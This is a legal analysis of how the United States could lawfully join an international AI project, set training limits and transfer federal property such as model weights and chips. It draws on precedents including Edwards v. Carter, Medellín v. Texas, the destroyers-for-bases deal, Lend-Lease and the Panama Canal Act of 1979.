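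In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements creating Intelsat. Governments signed one agreement, and a second was open to the telecommunications bodies they chose to represent them. Comsat signed for the United States, invested in the system, cast the American votes and managed the satellites. No president seems to have submitted Intelsat's founding agreements to the Senate as a treaty. Their legal basis was the 1962 act, in which Congress had told the President to arrange for foreign participation.

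The United States started with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat and could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. The allies also got a promise to renegotiate, and talks on the definitive agreements began in 1969. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself, with a transition until 1979.

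Forethought copies this arrangement mainly because it was quick and politically acceptable to the United States. A few allies could agree faster than the whole UN and could leave the hardest questions for later. The United States got control of the early decisions, which it thought mattered most, and in return accepted less influence later. Forethought concedes that this bargain may be harder to repeat with AGI. If the American lead were growing, the United States would have less reason to give up control later.

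Intelsat is good evidence that the United States can quickly join a body like this under a statute, but much weaker evidence about giving the body federal property. Comsat was a private company that had raised $200 million from investors, so its contribution did not have to come from the government. Congress could do the same for AI by creating a company to buy or license a model and represent the United States in the organization. But if the government had already taken over a developer, it would first have to transfer the models to the new company, which would also require a statute. The draft treaty would have to change too, because it gives companies no vote. Congress passed the 1962 act before the negotiations, so Intelsat does not meet Hathaway's condition that Congress vote on the finished text.

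### What the President could do alone

Courts usually judge a president's claim to act alone by a test from *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that presidential power depends on what Congress has done, and described three categories:

1. If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the President's power is at its greatest.
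2. If Congress has been silent, the President is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the answer depends on the circumstances.
3. If Congress is opposed, the President can rely only on powers that Congress cannot restrict.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) shows that a president can sometimes rely on Congress's silence for authority. An American engineering company said Iran owed it about $3.4 million for nuclear power plant studies, and had obtained a court order against Iranian assets in the United States. President Carter agreed to return those assets and move claims like the company's to an international tribunal in exchange for the release of the American hostages in Tehran. The Supreme Court upheld the deal. A statute authorized the transfer of the assets, which put that part in Jackson's first category. The Court found no statute that authorized suspending the lawsuits,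 but presidents had settled claims with foreign governments for nearly two centuries, and Congress had accepted the practice.

This reasoning would give a president little support for an AI charter. In 2008 the Supreme Court suggested that it applies only to a "narrow set of circumstances", where the practice is particularly old, and no president has ever given an AI model to an international organization. The case also did not let a president give away US property, because the assets were Iran's. The same is true of *United States v. Belmont* (1937), described in Justia's *The Domestic Obligation of Executive Agreements*. The Court enforced another agreement that a president had made alone, but the United States was collecting money that the Soviet Union had assigned to it.

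The President could still do some useful things alone. The State Department has relied only on the President's constitutional powers to make agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The same powers would probably support an agreement to exchange safety research, or to let British and American experts test each other's models for a few months, as long as no statute restricted the information. If the partners don't need a binding promise, the President can sign a non-binding document, as the United States did with an understanding on the military use of AI.

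*22 USC 2672* lets the secretary of state take part in international activities that no treaty or special statute covers, but it does not authorize joining an international organization, or participating in one for more than a year without approval by Congress. Read literally, the section limits only the power it grants, so a president could argue that it leaves the President's constitutional powers alone. A court could still take it as a sign that Congress expects to vote on membership, which would put a President who joined without a vote close to Jackson's third category.

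The Property Clause would make giving the organization federal models or chips even harder to defend. The President also cannot create a training limit for American companies just by promising one to other governments.

Presidents have been testing these limits by making trade deals without Congress's advance approval. These include one with Taiwan in 2023 and others with Britain and the European Union in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements*. Congress responded to the Taiwan deal with a statute that approved it and asserted congressional authority over trade. Hathaway (2009), in *Presidential Power over International Law*, argued that President Bush exceeded his powers by making the 2008 security agreement with Iraq on his own.

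Some scholars argue that a president needs no specific authority for an agreement if existing law already lets the executive carry it out and Congress has not objected. The example charter would fail even this looser test, because it requires new money and new rules for private companies.

### Which route for which obligation

Partner governments can check whether an American president has chosen a poor legal basis for an agreement. Since 2023 the State Department has had to tell Congress what legal authority it relies on for each agreement, and to publish most of these statements. Partners should worry if an agreement creates a permanent organization and the statement names no statute or earlier treaty. For the Board of Peace, a body President Trump set up for Gaza in January 2026, the State Department (2026) cited only the President's power to conduct foreign relations. By contrast, Just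 Security's *Some Questions About Trump's Executive Order Granting Privileges and Immunities* (2026) points out that the executive orders granting legal immunities to the WTO and to ITER, a fusion research project, name the statutes behind American participation. But the published list may be incomplete. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) counted 311 agreements and other instruments that the department had reported over eighteen months, and called for more timely and complete reporting.

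Another warning sign is a presidential promise to pay for 52% of the organization when Congress has appropriated nothing, because no American official can lawfully keep that promise. The other members should also be wary of important terms left to later side agreements. In 1957 the Supreme Court upheld an agreement about the prosecution of American soldiers in Japan, partly because the Senate had known of the plan when it consented to the underlying treaty. It is unclear whether the Court would have upheld the agreement if the Senate had not known.

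A statute approving the finished charter could cover most of the obligations below. If 67 senators support the project, the President could also submit the charter as a treaty, which would answer Tribe's objections and most of Yoo's. Congress would still have to pass a statute to provide the money.

| Obligation in the example charter | Best route | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the organization and accepting its voting rules | Statute approving the finished text, or a treaty | No statute or treaty covers membership |
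| Paying for the American share | Statute and appropriation | A pledge with no money behind it |
| Contributing federal models or chips | Statute that describes the property | The transfer papers cite only the President's powers |
| Limiting what American companies may train | Statute with penalties | The limit appears only in the international text |
| Limiting what the US military may train | Treaty if the votes exist, otherwise a statute | Nobody has consulted the Senate |
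| Exchanging safety research and testing models together for a short time | Sole executive agreement | The arrangement has no end date |
| Replacing the interim charter with a permanent one | A new vote in Congress | The President relies on the vote for the interim charter |

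## Obtaining authority to give federal property away

A president who has lawfully acquired a frontier model and agreed to share it still needs permission to give it away. The Property Clause gives Congress the "Power to dispose of" the territory "or other Property belonging to the United States", so the permission has to come from a statute or possibly an Article II treaty. Several statutes let officials sell, lend or give away federal equipment, but mostly equipment the government no longer needs. None clearly covers a current frontier model, so the example charter would need a new statute.

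### What the clause covers

The framers were thinking mainly of land in the West, but the clause covers much more than land. In *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to electricity. The federal government had built the Wilson Dam in Alabama to help ships navigate the Tennessee River and to power munitions plants. The dam could produce more electricity than the government needed, and a federal corporation agreed to sell some of it to the Alabama Power Company. Some of the company's shareholders sued. The Court ruled that the water power and the electricity both "constitute property belonging to the United States", and that Congress could dispose of them much as it could land or silver.

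If electricity counts as property, chips and data centers surely do. Model weights very probably do too, since the Court treated trade secrets as property in *Monsanto*. The Court held in 1840, in a case about lead mines, that Congress's power also covers leases. Calling a transfer a loan or a license would therefore probably not remove the need for Congress's permission.

*Ashwander* set loose conditions for disposing of federal property. The method has to suit the kind of property and serve the public interest "as distinguished from private or personal ends". An AI treaty with real benefits for the United States should meet both conditions.

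It is less clear whether giving someone a copy of the weights "disposes of" anything, because the government keeps the original. Presidents share intelligence with allies without relying on a property statute, and a president could argue that sharing weights is no different. The counterargument is that every copy gives up some of the exclusivity that makes a trade secret valuable. No court seems to have decided the question. The president's argument is fairly strong for a copy lent to a partner for a few weeks of safety tests. It is much weaker for a copy that an international organization is allowed to use to sell AI services, and it fails if the government transfers exclusive title.

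### The Panama Canal case

In September 1977 President Carter signed a treaty that would give Panama the American property in the Canal Zone in stages, ending with the canal itself on the last day of 1999. Carter sent the treaty only to the Senate. Sixty members of the House of Representatives sued, arguing that the Property Clause required the House to vote as well.

The trial judge, Barrington Parker, ruled in a *Memorandum Opinion* that the members of Congress who sued lacked standing, the right to bring the case. He reasoned that Carter had not nullified any vote they had cast and that they could still introduce a bill about the canal. In *Edwards v. Carter* (1978), the D.C. Circuit did not decide whether they had standing and ruled for Carter on the merits, two to one, while the Senate was still debating the treaty.

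The two judges in the majority started with the wording of the clause, which says that Congress "shall have Power" to dispose of property, not that only Congress shall have it. The Constitution uses the same words to give Congress power over foreign commerce, which treaties have always dealt with. The majority contrasted this with the rules on money, under which no one may draw from the Treasury except "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law" and bills to raise revenue must start in the House. A treaty therefore cannot spend money and apparently cannot impose taxes, but in the majority's view it can transfer property.

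The majority found support in the debates over the Constitution. Roger Sherman of Connecticut had proposed that no treaty should cede territorial rights without the approval of the whole legislature. The convention instead required the approval of two thirds of the Senate for every treaty. Virginia's ratifying convention later proposed requiring three quarters of both houses for treaties giving up territory, which also failed. The majority reasoned that nobody would have proposed these limits if the Property Clause already required a vote in the House.

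Earlier cases about treaties with Native American tribes also helped Carter. In *Holden v. Joy* (1872), the Supreme Court wrote that many authorities held that a treaty could convey good title to federal land without an act of Congress. In *Jones v. Meehan* (1899), it upheld the title of the Chippewa chief Moose Dung to land set aside by treaty. The D.C. Circuit admitted that these cases did not settle the matter. In *Holden*, for example, Congress had later recognized the transfer.

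Judge MacKinnon dissented. He valued the canal property at $8 billion and thought it unreasonable that the Constitution would protect $8 billion in cash more carefully than $8 billion in property. In 1787, two thirds of a bare quorum in the Senate would have been ten senators, possibly from only five states, and he thought the framers were unlikely to have let so few people and a president give away the country's property. He also argued that the tribes in the treaty cases were mostly keeping land they already owned, so those cases had little bearing on whether a treaty could give away the canal.

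MacKinnon's best evidence was the history of earlier property transfers to Panama. When the United States gave Panama waterworks and railroad land in 1943, both houses of Congress approved. Under a 1955 treaty, most of the property transfers could not happen until Congress passed a statute. The majority called this a policy choice and pointed out that other parts of the 1955 treaty had transferred property directly. MacKinnon replied that those were small boundary changes and that Congress had approved them afterwards.

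The majority's reading of the words is reasonable, but the same reading would let a president and 67 senators declare war by treaty, because the Constitution also says that Congress "shall have Power" to declare war. Hardly anyone thinks they could, and the majority had to treat war as a special case. The rejected proposals are better evidence, though MacKinnon suggested that delegates may have voted them down because they thought they already had protection under the Property Clause.

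### From a canal to a model

*Edwards* binds only the federal courts in Washington, D.C. On May 15, 1978, the Supreme Court declined to review the D.C. Circuit's ruling, but declining to hear a case does not mean the Court agrees with the result. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a treaty alone can give federal property to a foreign country.

The majority's reading of the clause does not depend on the property being land, since the clause covers territory and "other Property" in the same phrase. The canal treaty also transferred a railroad. But most of the historical evidence was about land. The founders worried about losing territory, and most of the earlier treaties settled boundaries or dealt with tribal land. A judge who disliked *Edwards* could limit it to treaties of that kind and require a statute for machines and software. The distinction would be slightly odd, but the precedents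 do not rule it out.

Whether the recipient is a country or an international organization matters less, because a treaty can create an organization and the majority's argument did not rely on Panama being a country. *Disposal by Treaty of United States Property Rights in Panama* (1967), a paper by Congress's research service, examined earlier draft treaties that would have put the canal under an organization called the "Joint Administration", with its own legal personality. The President of the United States would have appointed five of its nine board members and the President of Panama the other four. The organization would have had the use of the canal and taken over the assets and debts of the American company that ran it, but it would not have owed the United States the money invested in the canal.

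The Joint Administration closely resembled the example charter, with a narrow American majority and an expensive American asset. The paper asked whether the House had to vote on a transfer to the Joint Administration, as it did for a transfer to Panama itself. The two governments never signed the drafts, so no court had to answer the question.

Relying on *Edwards* would be of very little benefit to an AI project, because the House could approve the property transfer in the same bill as the project's funding.

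The majority in *Edwards* relied on the Senate's role in making treaties, which it distinguished from a president's much narrower power to act alone. It cited a 1940 legal opinion in which the attorney general refused to let President Roosevelt transfer some small torpedo boats to Britain but allowed him to transfer fifty destroyers.

### Fifty destroyers

In May 1940, Winston Churchill asked Roosevelt for forty or fifty old American destroyers. Britain needed them to protect its shipping from submarines and to defend against a German invasion. *Attorney General Robert Jackson's Brief Encounter* (Casto, 2010) explains why the law looked unfavorable. In June, Attorney General Robert Jackson advised that the Espionage Act of 1917 prohibited the sale of twenty torpedo boats to Britain. Congress then passed two more statutes intended to stop such deals. On August 2, Roosevelt and the cabinet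 still thought they would need Congress's approval.

Benjamin Cohen, a government lawyer, had written a memorandum in July arguing that they would not. Roosevelt at first rejected it, but Cohen and Dean Acheson, a future secretary of state, kept working on the argument. By August 15 Jackson was advising Roosevelt that the administration could go ahead without Congress, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center's *Destroyers for Bases Agreement, September 2, 1940*.

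The formal opinion followed on August 27. Jackson (1940), in *Acquisition of Naval and Air Bases in Exchange for Over-Age Destroyers*, had to deal with three statutes:

1. An 1883 law restricted the sale of old navy ships "unless the President of the United States shall otherwise direct in writing". Jackson read the exception as recognizing that the President could dispose of ships on other terms.
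2. One of the new 1940 laws required a senior officer to certify that the equipment was not essential to national defense. Jackson advised that the officer could consider what the United States would get in return. A destroyer could therefore be inessential partly because a naval base was worth more.
3. The Espionage Act prohibited sending a warship to a country at war if it had been built for that country's use. The destroyers were old ships that the Navy had built for itself, so Jackson concluded that the ban did not apply to them. The torpedo boats were still under construction, and he refused to approve their transfer.

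On September 2 the United States exchanged the destroyers for the right to lease bases in six British colonies. Britain gave base rights in Newfoundland and Bermuda for nothing in return, according to Roosevelt's message to Congress (American Presidency Project, 1940).

The legal scholars Edwin Borchard, Herbert Briggs and Edward Corwin all criticized the deal. Critics would call Jackson's reading of the statutes "tortured", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. Jackson later conceded that there had been "a respectable argument" against his conclusion. An early draft of his opinion suggested that Congress could not limit the President's authority here at all, but Casto describes how Jackson removed this from the final version. The three categories Jackson set out in the steel seizure case, twelve years after the deal, left little room for the idea.

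Jackson relied on statutes, so the destroyer deal only weakly supports the claim that a president acting alone can give away military property, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Jackson also stressed that the United States was making no promises about the future, and the example charter consists largely of such promises.

A president could still try something similar with AI. A senior officer might certify that a two-year-old model was no longer essential, considering that other countries would limit their own training in return. But no law like the 1883 one covers model weights, so the certificate would have no statutory basis. The organization would also want the newest model, which is more like the torpedo boats.

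### Lend-Lease

In March 1941 Congress gave Roosevelt the explicit authority that the destroyer deal had lacked. The Lend-Lease Act let the President "sell, transfer title to, exchange, lease, lend, or otherwise dispose of" defense articles to any country whose defense was vital to that of the United States. The Act applied notwithstanding any other law, so government lawyers did not have to argue that older restrictions did not apply. The President could accept payment in money, in property, or in "any other direct or indirect benefit".

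Several other clauses of Lend-Lease would be useful in a statute about AI. It covered equipment and the information that went with it, including plans, designs and prototypes. Recipients had to promise not to pass anything on to others without the President's consent. The President had to consult the head of the Army or Navy before giving away existing stocks, and could give away no more than $1.3 billion worth of them. He also had to report to Congress every ninety days. The main powers were due to expire in 1943, but Congress renewed them.

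The act would need changes, because it allowed transfers only to governments, not to international organizations. A spending limit would do little to control transfers of model weights, since making another copy costs almost nothing. Congress would do better to limit which models the organization receives and how many copies it may keep.

Congress can also write a much narrower permission. For example, *22 USC 3784*, from the statute that carried out the Panama Canal treaty, let the secretary of state convey the Panama Railroad to Panama on October 1, 1979. Naming the specific property works well for a railroad, which changes little from year to year. But an AI statute that named only today's models would soon be out of date, while one as broad as Lend-Lease would let a president give away models that Congress knew nothing about. A reasonable compromise would be to list the existing models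 and give Congress sixty days to object before each later one is transferred.

### What current statutes allow

Congress did not write the current disposal statutes with AI in mind. Some of them would still cover parts of a transfer.

Under the general law on surplus property, in Title 40 of the US Code, an agency must first decide that it does not need an item. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property, then checks whether any other agency needs it. If none does, GSA may sell, exchange or lease the item for cash, credit or "other property". Shares in an international organization might count as other property, so the government could perhaps trade old chips for part of its 52%. But it could hardly call its best chips surplus while agencies and companies were competing to buy more of them. The law also excludes government records, which might include a file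 of weights.

A similar rule applies to unneeded property abroad. MacKinnon suggested in *Edwards* that the United States might have used this rule for some of the property it left on Okinawa in 1971. The rule could help with an old American data center in Japan only if the government no longer wanted to use it. Another statute lets agencies give excess research equipment to schools and nonprofit organizations. The organization in the example charter would have trouble qualifying as a nonprofit because it would pay profits to its members.

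The Foreign Assistance Act lets the President give excess military equipment to foreign countries. In an unforeseen military emergency, the President can also give non-excess equipment from Pentagon stocks to a country or an international organization, ordinarily up to a total of $100 million a year. If a chip like the H100 costs $30,000, $100 million would cover about 3,300 chips. Running at full speed, those chips would take more than nine years to reach the charter's limit of 10^27 FLOP.

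The Arms Export Control Act is more promising for hardware. It lets the President sell or lease equipment from Pentagon stocks to an eligible international organization. Leases normally last no more than five years, and the President can end one at any time and demand the equipment back, which would suit a government cautious about lending its chips. However, the recipient usually has to pay, and the act limits the use of the equipment to purposes such as self-defense and collective security. Lending chips to an organization that sells AI services would be hard to justify under those purposes.

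The government's authority to transfer company shares comes mainly from the statute it used to acquire them. For example, the 2008 bank rescue act let the Treasury sell the assets it had bought, and the Treasury used that power to sell its shares in General Motors. But a power to sell assets does not necessarily include a power to give them away. If OpenAI does donate 5% of its equity to the government, Congress should specify at the time whether the government may pass the shares on.

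Patents are easier, at least if a license is enough. Federal agencies may license government-owned inventions, with or without royalties. Exclusive licenses generally require public notice and a finding that exclusivity is necessary to get the invention used. The licensing statute also lets an agency transfer ownership of a patent to another federal agency, but not to an outsider. In the 1970s, before Congress put the licensing power in a statute, several members of Congress argued in court that regulations letting agencies grant patent rights violated the Property Clause. Their case failed for lack of standing, as Parker noted, so the court did not decide the constitutional question.

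No equally general statute covers software or weights. The closest is a law on cooperative research, which lets a federal laboratory provide equipment and intellectual property to an outside partner for a joint project. If a national laboratory held the weights, it could probably let the organization's researchers study them under a research agreement, but it could not use the agreement to transfer ownership of the model or let the organization sell access worldwide.

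### How an unauthorized transfer comes to light

An official who gives away federal property without authority may not be caught for some time. An inspector general might notice in an audit that a thousand chips are missing from an agency's inventory. An unauthorized copy of a model's weights is harder to detect because the agency still has the original, so an auditor would need a record of every copy made.

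Members of Congress can also ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for a legal opinion. GAO wrote *Role of the House of Representatives in the Ratification Process* (1978) in response to a February 8 letter from Senator James McClure, who asked whether the House had to vote on the canal property. GAO published its answer on May 25, more than a month after the Senate approved the treaty. Later that year, Representative George Hansen and nineteen colleagues asked the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, whether the Army could legally spend money to move its bases before the canal treaties took effect. GAO can embarrass an administration and help Congress decide whether to cut off funds, but it can't order anyone to return a model.

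A lawsuit could stop a transfer if someone with standing sues early enough, but MacKinnon warned that once property is in foreign hands it is "difficult, if not impossible thereafter, to litigate or rescind the transfer". The D.C. Circuit (2002) later rejected another challenge connected with the canal, partly because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Some of their claims also depended on whether Panama had properly ratified the treaty, which the court considered a political question.

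The Supreme Court held in 1841 that a federal employee's position does not by itself include the power to dispose of federal property. The organization's other members should also care about this limit, because if an official hands over chips without permission, the United States may still own them and a later administration could demand them back.

| Asset | Existing authority | Gap | Clause a new statute would need |
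|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in Pentagon stocks | Sale or lease under the Arms Export Control Act; emergency gifts under the Foreign Assistance Act | The project's purposes do not fit, and emergency gifts are too small | Permission to lend or give listed chips to the organization for AI research and services |
| Other agencies' chips and data centers | Surplus property law | The government has to have no further need for them | Permission to transfer them even if an agency still needs them |
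| Company shares | The statute used to acquire them | It may allow sales but not gifts | The company, the number of shares, and whether votes go with them |
| Patents | Licensing by the agency that owns them | No transfer of ownership outside the government | Permission to assign the patents, or to license them for the organization's lifetime |
| Weights and other software | Cooperative research agreements, for joint projects only | No clear authority to transfer ownership or commercial rights | A definition covering weights and code, a choice between a copy and exclusive title, and a ban on passing them on without consent |

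## What a treaty can do alone and what needs a statute

If *Edwards* is right, a treaty can give away federal property without a vote in the House. But the treaty has to be self-executing, meaning it takes effect as domestic law without a further statute, and that depends mainly on its wording. A carefully worded treaty could probably give an international organization title to a model. A treaty could not appropriate money, though, and it almost certainly could not make an unlicensed training run a crime, so the example charter would need a statute in any case.

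### Medellín v. Texas

The leading case concerns José Medellín, a Mexican citizen who took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. A Texas court sentenced him to death. A treaty on consular relations required the police to tell him that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, but they had not done so.

Mexico sued the United States in the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States had violated the treaty in the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín. It required the United States to review their convictions and sentences, even if they had complained too late under state law. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply, but the Texas courts still refused to hear Medellín's claim.

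In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three. All the justices agreed that the United States had an international obligation to follow the ICJ's ruling. But the majority held that a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress implements it by statute, or if its terms show that the President and the Senate intended it to have domestic effect.

Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions in its own cases. The majority read these words as a promise that the government would act later, and noted that the clause does not use "shall" or "must". A country that wants to enforce an ICJ ruling can go to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. That veto would be no use against a ruling if American judges had to enforce it automatically.

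Bush's memorandum did not change the result. Once the Senate has consented to a treaty that is not self-executing, only Congress can turn it into domestic law, and a president who tries to do so alone falls into Jackson's third category. So a president could not repair a badly worded AI treaty by ordering American companies to obey it.

Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, thought the majority was looking for words that drafters rarely write. Britain nearly always requires an act of Parliament to give a treaty domestic effect, while the Netherlands applies many treaties directly, so negotiators have little reason to argue about a common formula. Breyer preferred to ask what a provision is about and whether judges could readily apply it. He would leave a promise not to go to war to politicians and have judges apply a rule about who inherits a house. The majority replied that under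 this approach senators could never be sure what they were voting for.

Ramsey (2015) also objects to the majority's approach, arguing that because the Constitution makes "all" treaties the supreme law of the land, the American negotiators' wishes should not be enough to stop judges from applying one. This objection is serious, but drafters of an AI charter must assume that the Supreme Court will follow *Medellín*. Breyer's point about silence also matters less for a new treaty, because its drafters know about the problem and can state which provisions take effect directly.

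### Three ways to word a transfer

Small differences in wording have decided property cases. The English text of an 1819 treaty with Spain about Florida provided that earlier Spanish grants of land "shall be ratified and confirmed". In 1829 the Supreme Court read this as a promise that Congress would confirm the grants. Four years later it looked at the Spanish text and decided that the treaty itself had confirmed them. The founding members of the example charter speak several languages, so their lawyers should compare every official version of the transfer clause.

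The *Panama Canal Treaty of 1977*, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, contains three kinds of wording that an AI treaty might use.

| Clause in an AI treaty | Similar words in the Panama treaty | Would a court probably enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The United States transfers to the Organization all right, title and interest in the models listed in Annex A." | The United States "transfers, without charge" its property | Yes, if *Edwards* is right |
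| "The United States shall transfer the models listed in Annex A to the Organization." | The canal "shall be turned over" | Probably not |
| "The United States shall seek legislation to transfer the models listed in Annex A." | The United States shall "seek special legislation" on pensions | No |

The clause uses the word "transfers," so it requires no further action by Congress. Ownership of property is also the kind of question that Breyer's dissent in *Medellín* would assign to judges, so both the majority and the dissent would probably accept the clause as self-executing. The same word can cover a future transfer, as in the Panama treaty, which used "transfers" for property that Panama would not receive until the end of 1999.

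This clause could still fail in several ways. The Senate could attach a declaration that the treaty is not self-executing, as it did in 1992 with the main articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Congress could also cancel a future transfer by passing a statute, because a later statute overrides a treaty in domestic law. And the organization might own the weights but be unable to sue for a copy. Courts generally presume that even a self-executing treaty does not let private parties sue, and it is unclear whether they would apply that presumption to an international organization.

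"Shall transfer" is harder to classify. The majority in *Medellín* implied that "shall" is stronger than "undertakes". But the clause still requires an official to act later, and a judge would probably want Congress to authorize the transfer first.

A promise to "seek" legislation is weak even in international law, since a president who sends Congress a bill has arguably kept the promise, whatever Congress does next. Partner governments should instead ask for a promise to adopt the legislation. Parties to a 1951 treaty on plant diseases, for example, "undertake to adopt" the necessary legislative measures. An American court would not enforce that promise either, but the United States would break the treaty if Congress refused.

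### Money, taxes and crimes

The D.C. Circuit noted in *Edwards* that a treaty alone cannot appropriate federal money and probably cannot impose taxes. Senators had taken a similar view of taxes in 1844, when they objected to a treaty limiting certain import duties for at least three years because they considered setting duties to be Congress's job.

The usual view is that a treaty cannot create crimes, though the Constitution does not expressly forbid it. The Supreme Court held in 1812 that federal judges cannot punish conduct that Congress has not made a crime. In 1925 a federal judge in Connecticut applied the same idea to a treaty with Britain about liquor smuggling and held that the treaty had not created a new offense.

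After ratifying the example charter as a treaty, the government would therefore still have three large tasks, including obtaining money to compensate a developer's owners.

The United States would also need money for its share of the project. Founding members would invest in proportion to their equity, and Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that amount from its shareholders, the American share of 52% would be $520 billion. Forethought would like training runs to be three or even ten times larger than they would otherwise be. The United States could pay partly in kind, and a self-executing treaty might be enough to transfer a model as part of that payment. But data centers need electricity and staff, which would require appropriations.

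Finally, nobody could punish a company for training a model without permission. Under the charter, "member countries agree to" a limit of 10^27 FLOP, so a court following *Medellín* would probably hold that the limit does not bind companies directly. If an American developer exceeded it, the United States might be in breach of the charter even though the developer had broken no American law. Federal inspectors would also need legal authority to enter the data center and check.

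### Whether Congress needs the treaty

Congress usually has to base a statute on one of the powers listed in the Constitution. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court decided that a treaty can support a statute that might otherwise be beyond those powers. Lower courts had struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds. The United States then made a treaty with Britain to protect birds that flew between Canada and the United States, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri argued that hunting was a matter for the states. The Court upheld the law 7–2, reasoning that Congress could pass the laws needed to implement a valid treaty.

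*Bond v. United States* (2014) made the limits of this power less certain. Carol Anne Bond spread irritating chemicals on the property of a woman who was having an affair with her husband, and the woman suffered a minor thumb burn. Prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned her convictions, but only three justices relied on constitutional grounds. The majority did not reconsider *Holland* and held that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover an ordinary local assault.

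The dispute over *Holland* should matter little for AI. Frontier developers buy chips and sell services across state and national borders, so Congress could limit their training runs under its commerce power even without a treaty. *Bond* is more useful as a guide to drafting. A statute that copied the charter's vague condition that a model must not be able to "meaningfully automate" AI research would invite arguments about what Congress meant. A criminal statute should define the prohibited training run in its own words and include a numerical threshold.

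### The Panama Canal Act of 1979

President Carter won in *Edwards*, but he still needed the House to pass a statute. The Panama treaty required the United States to run the canal until the end of 1999 through a new agency, the Panama Canal Commission, set up under American law. The old canal agencies had to stop operating in the former Canal Zone when the treaty took effect. The Senate had arranged for the treaty to take effect on October 1, 1979, even if Congress had not passed a statute by then. Without a statute, no agency would then have had clear authority to run the canal.

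This gave House members who had opposed the transfer a second chance to set conditions. Several committees worked on the bills, and an immigration subcommittee held a hearing, which is recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Panama Canal Treaty Implementation* (1979). On September 20 the House rejected a compromise bill by 203 votes to 192. It approved a revised version six days later, and Carter signed the *Panama Canal Act of 1979* on September 27, four days before the deadline.

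The administration wanted the Commission to be a government corporation that could spend its own income. Congress instead made it depend on appropriations, so the House would keep voting on the canal's budget. The act also listed costs the Commission had to cover before Panama could receive up to $10 million a year from any surplus.

Congress also asserted its power over the property. Under a section now in the U.S. Code's *Part 5*, the government could dispose of American property in Panama only under a law enacted by Congress. The next section authorized transfers, with conditions. Except for the railroad and other property due on the first day, the President had to report to Congress before each transfer, describing the property, certifying whether Panama was complying with the treaty, and explaining the timing. The canal itself could not go to Panama before December 31, 1999. The act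 originally required 180 days' notice of transfers, but Congress dropped the waiting period in 1985, according to the U.S. Code's *Transfer of property to Republic of Panama* (2020).

Carter (1979), in *Panama Canal Act of 1979 Statement on Signing H.R. 111 Into Law*, maintained that the treaty was self-executing as to property and needed no further authorization. The act's statement of purpose leaves the issue open by describing the legislation as "necessary or desirable". Because Panama received the property under both a treaty and a statute, the transfer does not prove that a treaty alone would have been enough. It does show that the House can control a transfer through its power over the money and rules needed to carry it out. A president who sent an AI charter only to the Senate should expect the House to use that power again.

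### Bound abroad, powerless at home

Carter got his statute just in time, but Bush never got one for Medellín's case. Bush wanted the United States to comply with its obligations, but he had no power to make Texas do so, and Congress, which might have had that power, did not use it. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, and the ICJ ruled the following January that the United States had violated its obligations.

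An AI charter could fail in the same way. Suppose the Senate consents, the President ratifies, and the House then refuses to provide money or penalties. International law generally does not accept a country's own laws as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The other founding members, which may already have stopped their own large training runs, would be entitled to the American contribution, but U.S. officials could not lawfully pay it. Those members might then suspend their own promises and start training again. In *Medellín*, the justices said that a president may carry out a treaty by other lawful means, so the President might let the organization's researchers study a model under existing law, but that would be much less than the other members had bargained for.

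The simplest way to avoid this is to pass the statute before ratifying the treaty. The treaty could also provide that it takes effect only if Congress approves. Judge MacKinnon pointed out in *Edwards* that a Senate committee had once recommended such a clause and that the Panama treaty could have included one. If the United States joins by congressional-executive agreement, the approving statute should also implement the charter, because approval alone would not be enough. When Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it provided that any term inconsistent with federal law would have no effect.

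A workable act for the example charter would have to do the following:

1. Approve a specific text, and allow the President to join only once the money and penalties are in place.
2. List the models, chips and other property to transfer, and state whether the organization receives title, a loan or a copy.
3. Require a report to Congress before each transfer, as the Panama act did.
4. Authorize the taking of any private property the project needs, and appropriate money to compensate the owners.
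5. Fund the American share, and set rules for valuing in-kind contributions.
6. Name the agency that will deliver the property and cast the American votes.
7. Define which training runs need permission, and provide for inspections, fines and prison terms.
8. Set a procedure for the organization's later decisions. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result in *Medellín*, mentioned the 120-day waiting period that Congress uses for fishery agreements.
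9. State who can sue, and in which court. For investment disputes, Congress has told federal courts to enforce international arbitrators' money awards like final judgments of a state court.
10. Make the necessary exceptions to secrecy and export laws.
11. Expire when the interim charter does, so that Congress has to vote on its replacement.

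## Writing a statute for dangerous assets: nuclear material and the IAEA

In 1957 Congress authorized the executive to supply the newly founded IAEA with 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, a closely guarded strategic material that can fuel reactors or, when concentrated enough, bombs. The statute's wording would need few changes to cover chips but many more to cover model weights. It is no precedent for the part of the example charter that puts an international body in charge of American research.

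### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations, so the plan failed.

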